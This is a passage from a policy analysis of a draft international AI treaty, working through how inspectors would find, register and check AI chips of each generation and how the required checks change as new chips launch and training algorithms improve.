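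The threshold depends on computing power, so no generation is exempt. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long that many would take to complete a forbidden training run. Sixteen H100s training in 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak rate would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Fifty A100s, which cannot train in 8-bit floating point, would take about four years to reach 10^24, so the rule is somewhat stricter for A100s than it needs to be.

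A more serious problem is that the draft doesn't limit how many small sets a country may contain. Ten sets of 16 H100s would be enough for a run of 10^24 operations in six months at 40 percent utilisation. The draft bans owners from combining or networking such sets, or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring, and restricts research on training methods that would work across scattered sites. States must also make "reasonable efforts" to notice when sales create a new cluster. But the draft doesn't require a register of chips outside declared clusters, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain once owners have declared the clusters. Random checks cover only declared chips, so the draft depends on someone noticing when owners combine undeclared ones.

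### Share of the stock and absolute number

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and not just from their share of the total. They are responding to the objection that old chips are hard to find and hardly worth the effort, since new production will soon make them a small share of the total. Production is changing quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the B300 already generated most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10 percent.

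Suppose one goal quantity, 16,000 H100-equivalents, stays hidden. That is enough for a run of 10^26 operations in six months, and it is 0.14 percent of the Nvidia chips in the October 2025 snapshot. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing power did in the year to mid-2026, the hidden share falls to 0.008 percent after three years. But as long as the chips keep working, they can still complete that run in six months, or carry out 100 runs of 10^24 operations at once, each of which would break the draft's limit.

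The next table shows how many six-month runs the unmonitored part of the snapshot could support at different levels of coverage:

| Coverage of computing power | Unmonitored H100-equivalents | Simultaneous runs of 10^26 | Simultaneous runs of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (Blackwell only) | 5 million | 310 | 31,000 |
| 97% (Blackwell and Hopper) | 320,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 114,000 | 7 | 710 |
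| 99.9% | 11,400 | fewer than one | 71 |
| 99.99% | 1,140 | fewer than one | 7 |

Scher and colleagues are right that a high percentage can be misleading. If inspectors covered 97 percent of the computing power, the remainder could still support 2,000 forbidden runs. They would have to cover all but one part in 71,000 to leave too little for even one run. In practice the missing chips would have many owners, most with no interest in a secret training run. Even so, no search is likely to come close to that standard, which is one reason the draft also relies on research restrictions, interviews and whistleblowers.

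A chip's share of the total matters more if a treaty covers only the most capable AI at any given time. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers with more computing power tend to have more capable systems, so under such a treaty it might be enough to watch those with the most. Old chips would then matter less as the largest clusters grew. The MIRI draft instead sets a fixed limit, so a hidden cluster remains just as much of a concern when larger ones exist.

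A100s and H100s would remain a noticeable share of the stock for longer if the draft's Executive Council strictly used its powers over chip production and research. The council, which at first consists of the United States and China, could cap annual chip production at a level that allows replacements and modest growth. The draft also restricts research on faster chips and on better ways to make them.

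The argument about absolute numbers shows that the search can't stop at the newest chips, but inspectors could still start with them.

### Locating chips already sold

Appendix D of the draft sorts the search by cluster size. The following table converts the sizes into chips of two generations and lists the methods that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful for domestic authorities:

| Cluster in H100-equivalents | A100s | B200s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration | Most useful methods |
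|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 400 | 12 days | Day 10 | Mandatory reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 320 | 40 | 117 days | Day 100 | Mandatory reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 51 | 6 | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reports, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

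The times assume 8-bit training at half the peak rate, so A100s would take about twice as long.

On the first day, every owner of a covered cluster has to report it. Officials go to the largest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. They then compare the reports with sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a buyer appears in the sales records but has reported nothing, officials can interview the people who built or maintain its data centre, and then inspect the site. Most large data centres can keep their chips. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents have to move them to monitored facilities, and inspectors accompany major transfers.

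Each deadline is close to the time the smallest cluster in its size band would need to complete a forbidden run, but larger clusters in the band would finish much sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents has until day 10 but needs only 1.3 days per run, so it could finish seven runs before the deadline. Officials would therefore also have to deal with the clusters within each band in order of size, largest first.

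Sorting by computing power also puts many older chips later in the queue. A site with 4,000 Blackwell chips has about 10,100 H100-equivalents and must register on day 1. A site with 4,000 A100s has about 1,260 and gets until day 10, while one with 300 A100s has up to two years. This order is reasonable for checking sites, since the faster clusters are more urgent and easier to find. Using it for declarations would give owners of small, old clusters two years to hide them, but the rule that everyone reports on the first day avoids most of that problem.

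The draft gives inconsistent final deadlines. Article V gives states 120 days to find, register and consolidate all covered clusters, while Appendix D allows two years for the smallest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged search may give states more opportunities to hide chips.

Sales records are probably the best source for old chips, but Appendix D calls only for records from "the previous few years". Nvidia has sold the A100 since 2020, so records for a treaty signed in 2027 would have to go back about seven years to cover every A100. The records also don't show where chips went after a smuggler or second-hand dealer bought them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have already been smuggled into China.

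They also propose paying owners to come forward. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them. Article V treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so a state could not hide working A100s by reporting them as scrap.

Other governments would have to check that the domestic search was honest. Scher and colleagues rate sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, though the inspectors might see only samples of the sales data. Satellites help little with clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents and not at all with clusters of 100.

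### The stages before the treaty

Some of the search would begin before states agreed to any limit. Appendix C describes a hypothetical path in six stages, which Scher and colleagues present as an illustration and not as a recommendation:

| Stage | What happens | What it means for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin sharing information | They start tracking chips and publish limited declarations |
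| 2 | They open secure channels and announce major training runs in advance | They confidentially exchange data-centre locations and capacities each year |
| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them | They prepare rules for consolidating chips and monitoring production |
| 4 | The agreement takes effect | Owners register clusters, and inspectors monitor them |
| 5 | Researchers and governments work on making superintelligence safe | Controls continue |
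| 6 | States allow superintelligence under safeguards | Safety mechanisms remain |

No stage separates chips by generation. The early stages matter most for old chips, because their sales records and the people who remember where they went may disappear while governments negotiate. But governments also learn from early talks that they may soon have to declare their chips. Appendix D therefore calls for states to begin monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force. An A100 cluster would need about 3,200 chips to reach that size, so this early monitoring would miss many of the older, smaller clusters.

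### What the ownership figures count

Some of the search could start from public data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how much computing power different companies hold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite it for the claim that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (78 percent) have a known owner.

These are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI gives its ownership shares in terms of total computing power, and it estimates that the world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The figures for China also support this reading. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the untraced total to China. Huawei made about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, and Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, which it designed for the Chinese market. Together these come to 2.75 million chips, far more than 1.12 million, but about 930,000 H100-equivalents,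 which is much closer. The comparison would be weaker if the 15.7 million already included many Chinese owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, but what might be hidden depends on the unit. If the figure is in H100-equivalents, the missing chips could be 400,000 Blackwells or 3.2 million A100s, either of which would be enough for about 60 hidden runs of 10^26 operations.

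For the five largest American cloud and internet companies, "traced" means that Epoch AI has estimated their chip ownership from financial data. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, and adjusts the result for their reported capital spending. This is a good way to estimate ownership, but it doesn't provide the serial numbers or addresses an inspector would need. The dataset also doesn't cover who uses the chips, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they train on.

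The published totals do not show directly whether old models are over-represented among the untraced chips, but there are three reasons to think they are. First, the ownership data begin in 2022. If about 700,000 A100s were already in use by then, as Epoch AI's older estimate implies, the data omit roughly 40 percent of all Ampere chips. Among the chips the data do cover, 22 percent of the computing power is untraced. Second, ownership used to be less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest companies held 63 percent of the world's computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Third, old chips have had more time to be resold, and second-hand sales do not appear in Nvidia's revenue.

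However, most of the missing computing power must be in newer Nvidia chips or in other makers' chips. The Ampere chips sold since 2022 amount to 320,000 H100-equivalents, so even if none of them had a known owner, they would be only 7 percent of the 4.5 million untraced. Adding the earlier A100s to both figures raises this to about 11 percent. An inspectorate that wants to find as much computing power as possible should look for recent chips first. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, it would also have to look for older ones, because 700,000 A100s are enough for about 1,400 forbidden runs.

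### Cost, intrusion and small owners

A search this wide would be expensive and intrusive. Scher and Thiergart say that which compute needs monitoring depends on which AI activities are dangerous, how efficient algorithms and chips become, and whether developers can train across many sites. If all of these turn out favourably, inspectors might need to watch only the 50 largest data centres. Scher and Thiergart think it more likely that inspectors will have to monitor much more.

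The draft treaty counts every generation largely because training can be spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to cheat could afford to split 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres, even if this raised the cost of a training run by 30 percent. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that monitoring only large data centres would give cheaters a reason to use small ones. Similarly, monitoring only new chips would push violators towards old ones.

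Scher and Thiergart don't estimate the cost in money. In the worked example of random checks, detecting a diversion large enough for a run of 10^24 operations took more than 400 inspectors, somewhat more than the IAEA had in 2021. The draft would need more people than this because inspectors would at first have continuous access to monitored sites, and because the search for undeclared chips would require additional staff.

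Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would also burden industry and financial markets and delay useful AI. They reply that many experts see around a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments do not accept even far smaller risks in any other field. Readers who think the danger is much lower or further off may want a higher training limit, which could also loosen the rule for unmonitored sets. With a limit of 10^26 operations, the same two-year calculation would allow sets of 1,600 H100-equivalents, or about 5,100 A100s, and most small owners would be exempt.

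Another objection is that the draft is too permissive. If a state openly abandoned the treaty, it would still have its chips and could start a large training run at once. Without existing chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to build the necessary hardware. Scher and colleagues would let states keep their chips because they are optimistic that monitoring and enforcement would be enough, and because people benefit from running existing AI models.

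Monitoring can expose private data and military secrets. According to Scher and Thiergart, cameras in a data centre reveal relatively little, but repeating part of an owner's computations can be quite invasive. At sensitive sites, the draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access and relies more on automated checks. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may see such exceptions as unfair. The exceptions could also weaken the search for old chips, since a government could move the chips to a military site. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities.

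The draft could also give governments more power over their own citizens, because governments would track researchers as well as chips. Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence could leave a handful of people in control of it, which they consider a far greater danger. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states as safeguards. The comparison will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a real prospect.

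Few individuals own enough chips to have to move them, mainly because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners who have to move their chips would keep ownership and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or other support for universities and start-ups that put their chips in large data centres.

This defence will weaken as chips get cheaper. At a hypothetical price of $2,000 each, 51 used A100s would cost about $100,000. Gaming cards could also be a problem, because the draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. Measured by TPP, an internet café with 38 Nvidia RTX 5090 cards would have a covered cluster. According to MIRI's summary, most ordinary processors and gaming cards are too weak to need monitoring for now, so the final text would need a clearer exemption.

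Relocation would also affect owners of old chips more. The draft requires owners to move clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents, which includes a site with 3,000 A100s but not one with 400 Blackwell chips. The owner of the A100s would have to transport more than seven times as many chips as the Blackwell site holds, with less total computing power. A government could reduce that burden by offering to buy the old chips, which would be relatively cheap.

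## What a new generation does to the allocation

A real inspectorate would have to plan for a changing stock of chips, whereas the worked examples so far have assumed a fixed one. The best share of checks for each generation equals its share of the computing power, and a launch changes those shares quickly. The table shows the change from Hopper to Blackwell, using Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales. The last two columns give the checks needed every six months for a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of 16,000 H100-equivalents, the goal quantity in the earlier inspection game.

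| Quarter | Blackwell's share of new computing power | Blackwell's share of the stock | Hopper's share of the stock | Hopper stock (H100-equivalents) | Checks on Hopper | Checks on all generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 0% | 0% | 91% | 3.13 million | 590 | 650 |
| October–December 2024 | 41% | 11% | 82% | 3.86 million | 720 | 880 |
| January–March 2025 | 77% | 29% | 66% | 4.24 million | 790 | 1,200 |
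| April–June 2025 | 87% | 42% | 54% | 4.49 million | 840 | 1,550 |
| July–September 2025 | 95% | 54% | 43% | 4.62 million | 870 | 2,000 |

Hopper's share of the checks should have halved over this year, but the number of Hopper checks should have risen by almost half, because Nvidia was still adding to the Hopper chips it had already sold. An inspectorate would have needed to hire new staff for Blackwell, since moving staff from Hopper would have left too few there. If it had stayed at the 880 checks that were enough at the end of 2024, its chance of detecting the diversion would have fallen to 71 percent by late October 2025, even with those checks divided optimally between generations.

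Blackwell overtook all older chips combined around the end of August 2025, if sales were steady within the quarter. At the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges, this could have happened as early as the end of June or not until after October. Blackwell's share of new sales had passed half at least two quarters earlier, so an inspectorate that followed sales figures would have shifted its checks to Blackwell too soon. If it had allocated 1,200 checks in early 2025 in proportion to each generation's share of that quarter's sales, Hopper would have received about 270 instead of 790. The inspectorate would have had a 64 percent chance of detecting a diversion of Hopper chips, and it would not have checked Ampere at all.

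Just after its launch, the newest generation is also a poor source of chips for a violator, because few exist. The hidden run of 10^26 operations would have required 3 percent of all B200s sold in late 2024, but only 0.25 percent of the Blackwell chips a year later.

The earlier change from Ampere to Hopper followed the same pattern. In an older Epoch AI series, which subtracts failed chips, Ampere's share of Nvidia's total computing power fell from 87 percent at the end of 2022 to 21 percent at the end of 2024, although Ampere's own computing power was about a tenth higher by then. Epoch AI found that older generations tended to fall below half of the total about four years after their introduction. Hopper took only about three, so inspectors may have less time to adjust in future.

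### When better algorithms shrink the goal quantity

A launch changes how inspectors should divide their checks, while better algorithms change how many checks they need. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the number is roughly

n ≈ 3Q / M

where Q is the computing power of the declared stock and M is the goal quantity. If owners retire a fraction r of a generation each year and M falls by a factor of g, the checks that generation needs grow by a factor of g × (1 − r) a year. With a tenth of the chips retired and a threefold fall in M, that factor is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7.

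The next table applies this to the Hopper chips sold by October 2025, with the same goal quantity of 16,000 H100-equivalents at the start:

| Years later | Hopper stock left (H100-equivalents) | Checks if the goal quantity is fixed | Checks if it falls 1.5-fold a year | Checks if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.65 million | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| 1 | 4.18 million | 780 | 1,170 | 2,350 |
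| 2 | 3.76 million | 700 | 1,590 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 3.39 million | 630 | 2,140 | 17,100 |
| 4 | 3.05 million | 570 | 2,890 | 46,200 |

If each inspector makes a thousand checks a year, as Shavit assumes, Hopper would need about two inspectors at the start and more than 90 after four years in the threefold case. Owners would have to retire two thirds of their chips every year to offset a threefold fall in the goal quantity. If they retire 10 percent a year, the workload grows whenever the goal quantity falls by more than 10 percent a year, which could happen even if algorithms improve slowly.

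The whole stock would need far more checks. If total computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as the world's did in the year to mid-2026, and the goal quantity fell by two-thirds each year, the number of checks would grow almost eightfold a year. Within two years, the 2,130 checks in the inspection game would become about 130,000 every six months, enough work for 260 inspectors. A cap on chip production, which Scher and colleagues include in their draft treaty, would remove most of the growth in stock but wouldn't slow the fall in the goal quantity.

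The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate of a historical average, so it is a weak basis for planning staffing several years ahead. The draft treaty also restricts research on algorithms, partly to slow this trend. But progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar jump would reduce the goal quantity from 16,000 to about 2,200 H100-equivalents, and 2,130 checks would then have only a 34 percent chance of detecting a diversion.

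A treaty can also hold the goal quantity fixed. If it sets a permanent limit on the number of operations in a run, inspectors always look for the same amount of missing computing power, and old chips need fewer checks each year. This makes budgets predictable, but inspectors could meet their target every year while the danger grew. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after three years a run just below the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much computation today. A fixed goal quantity is reasonable only if the research restrictions work or if the treaty sets its limit low enough to leave room for several years of progress.

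### Rubin's first quarter

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026. The platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its first quarter of production shipments (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). That was 19 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter.

Nvidia's preliminary specifications list a Rubin chip at about 17,500 trillion operations per second in 8-bit floating point, or 8.8 H100-equivalents, and about 4,000 trillion in 16-bit, or 4 H100-equivalents. The choice of format hardly mattered for Hopper and Blackwell, but for Rubin it changes the H100-equivalent count by a factor of more than two. Under the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, an owner could keep three Rubin chips counted by 16-bit speed, but only one if total processing performance is based on 8-bit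 speed.

Nvidia has not said how many Rubin chips it sold. At an assumed price of $60,000 each, $20 billion would buy about 330,000, with the combined computing power of 2.9 million H100s at 8 bits or 1.3 million at 16 bits. These totals are probably too high, because the platform's revenue also includes other hardware, such as Vera processors. If Rubin's share of chip sales matched its share of data-centre revenue, it would have supplied about a fifth of Nvidia's new computing power at 16 bits and a little over a third at 8 bits. Blackwell supplied 41 percent in the last quarter of 2024.

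Adding 330,000 Rubin chips to the October 2025 snapshot gives this allocation, which leaves out the many Blackwell chips sold in between:

| Generation | Checks before Rubin | Checks with Rubin rated at 16 bits | Checks with Rubin rated at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hopper | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Blackwell | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Rubin | 0 | 250 | 550 |
| Total | 2,130 | 2,380 | 2,680 |

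Rubin requires 250 to 550 extra checks, and the other generations still need at least as many as before. Without extra staff, the chance of detection would fall from 95 percent to about 91 percent in the 8-bit case. An inspectorate should plan for the 8-bit rating because a violator who can train in that format would need only about 1,800 Rubin chips, or 25 racks of 72, for the hidden run.

New chips also start work sooner. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers brought Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the first Blackwell systems. Scher and colleagues' draft would have states update their chip registers every 90 days, so a new rack could run for two months before it appeared in a register. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before any transfer of chips, which would close that gap if the inspectorate updated its own list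 as each notice arrived.

### What to recalculate at each launch

These examples suggest a review procedure that separates routine arithmetic from political decisions. The following version is a proposal, though the 90-day registers, the model tests and the review conferences come from the draft treaty:

| What to update | When | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip model | Before the first deliveries | Tests of sample chips in every common number format | Inspectorate, by formula |
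| Computing power of each group of chips | Every 90 days | Registers, factory records and destruction certificates | Inspectorate, by formula |
| Checks for each group | Every 90 days | Speed, stock and goal quantity | Inspectorate, by formula |
| Goal quantity | Every year, and after any major advance in training methods | Tests of models from declared training runs | Inspectorate, within an agreed range |
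| Training limit and end of coverage | Every three years, or when the goal quantity leaves its range | All of the above | Member states |

The inspectorate should test speeds itself because a manufacturer may emphasise the number format that makes its chip look best. It should also check how many chips share a rack or a site, since larger units change how long each check takes.

Inspectors should leave a generation only when the number of checks it needs falls, which happens much later than its share falls. If 10 percent of chips are retired each year, about 117,000 H100-equivalents of Hopper would have left service in the third quarter of 2025, while Nvidia sold another 129,000. Hopper sales fell further in October, so the stock would have peaked around the end of September. Even then, inspectors could have started to move on only if the goal quantity stayed fixed.

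An inspectorate can start hiring before a new generation of chips launches. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 percent in its 2028 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has committed to buying $203 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in that year. Revenue forecasts are a rough guide, because newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar, but they give the inspectorate about a year to recruit and train people.

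### Verifying scrapped and resold chips

The 10 percent retirement rate is an assumption, and there is no good data on it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls chip lifetimes "a matter of controversy" and says that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. An inspectorate that recorded every destroyed chip would soon have better figures than those available now.

Scher and colleagues' draft requires officials to supervise and certify every destruction, and forbids owners to salvage or resell parts without permission. Otherwise, owners could use working memory or processors from several broken servers to make one that runs.

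Random checks are a weaker safeguard for scrap than for working chips. If inspectors overlook a missing chip in a data centre, they may still ask for it six months later, but nobody will ask for a chip that has left the list as scrap, so it makes sense for inspectors to witness every destruction. If owners scrapped a tenth of the Hopper chips each year, inspectors would have to witness the destruction of about 590,000. If one inspector could match the serial numbers of 200 chips a day and watch them being shredded, the job would take almost 3,000 working days a year, or around 14 inspectors. Sending the chips to a few central sites could reduce that number, but inspectors would then have to seal and track the shipments.

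Resale needs different checks because the chip still works. A launch probably increases resale, because companies that buy Rubin make room by selling older servers. Under the draft, a buyer with no more than 16 H100-equivalents doesn't have to declare them, so a large declared cluster could gradually turn into many small undeclared ones. A goal quantity of 16,000 could be divided into a thousand undeclared sets of 16. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid monitoring, but an ordinary sale to many honest buyers might not count as evasion.

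A simple remedy is to keep every registered chip on the register for life, no matter how many chips its new owner has. The seller would report the serial numbers and the buyer's address before the sale, and the buyer would confirm that the chips arrived. Inspectors could then check a random sample of buyers soon after delivery. The draft omits such a register because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain, but that expectation is less plausible after two or three generations of resale.

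### Evidence that justifies ending coverage

A generation's small share of the total is no reason to stop checking it, because all unchecked chips together must stay well below the goal quantity, as in the inspection game. Nuclear safeguards similarly end only when nobody can practically recover the material. With the original goal quantity and a 90 percent chance of detection, the limit on unchecked chips was about 3,700 H100-equivalents, or 11,700 A100s. To get below that limit, the inspectorate would need destruction certificates for nearly 99 percent of the A100s sold since 2022, and would also have to account for those sold earlier.

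Assumptions about lifetimes cannot replace certificates. If a constant 10 percent of A100s failed each year, those sold since 2022 would take about 42 years to fall to this level. If they lasted five years on average, with the spread in Epoch AI's older estimate, they would take eight to nine years. Both assumptions are simple, and an inspectorate that relied on the second could stop checking more than 30 years too early if the first were right.

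The permitted remainder also shrinks with the goal quantity. If it falls threefold each year, 3,700 H100-equivalents become about 140 after three years, or roughly 430 A100s. A decision to end coverage could therefore be safe when the member states make it but unsafe a year later. They should keep the remaining chips on an inactive list, with owners still reporting sales and destruction, so that inspections can resume without a new search.

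### Automatic adjustment and renegotiation

If the treaty includes the formulas, the inspectorate can respond to a new chip without governments having to negotiate each number. That removes an opportunity for states to protect their own manufacturers. It also makes a commitment to inspect more credible, because a state cannot delay the next increase by refusing to meet.

Formulas work well for stock and speed, which inspectors can count and test. They work less well for the goal quantity, which depends on algorithmic progress that nobody can measure so directly. If a treaty assumed a threefold fall each year and the true rate was 1.5-fold, the goal quantity would be 32 times too low after five years, and inspectors would make 32 times as many checks as they needed. If the true rate was faster than the treaty assumed, they would miss diversions that mattered. Testing models from declared runs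 would help correct the rate, as Scher and colleagues propose, but it would not reveal methods that a state had developed in secret.

Renegotiation lets governments weigh such evidence, but it may be too slow. The draft schedules review conferences every three years, while less than two years passed between the first Blackwell sales and Rubin's launch. Between conferences, the head of the inspectorate may immediately change the training limits or the size of an unmonitored cluster if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.

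Scher and colleagues see requiring consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty, but the requirement also lets one state block a tightening that algorithmic progress has made necessary. Thirty days is too short to compensate for this, because inspectors working at the normal pace would make only about 350 checks in that time, and a jump like the transformer's would require about 2,560. A tightening could instead stay in force until the council agreed to reverse it, though states would probably accept this only if the treaty limited how far the inspectorate could go alone.

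If the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster fell threefold a year, it would be below 2 after two years, which is less than a single B200. A few years later it would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. An automatic rule should therefore stop lowering the threshold at an agreed minimum. It should also require member states to meet before the threshold gets there, while they still have time to strengthen the research restrictions or find another way to verify the treaty.
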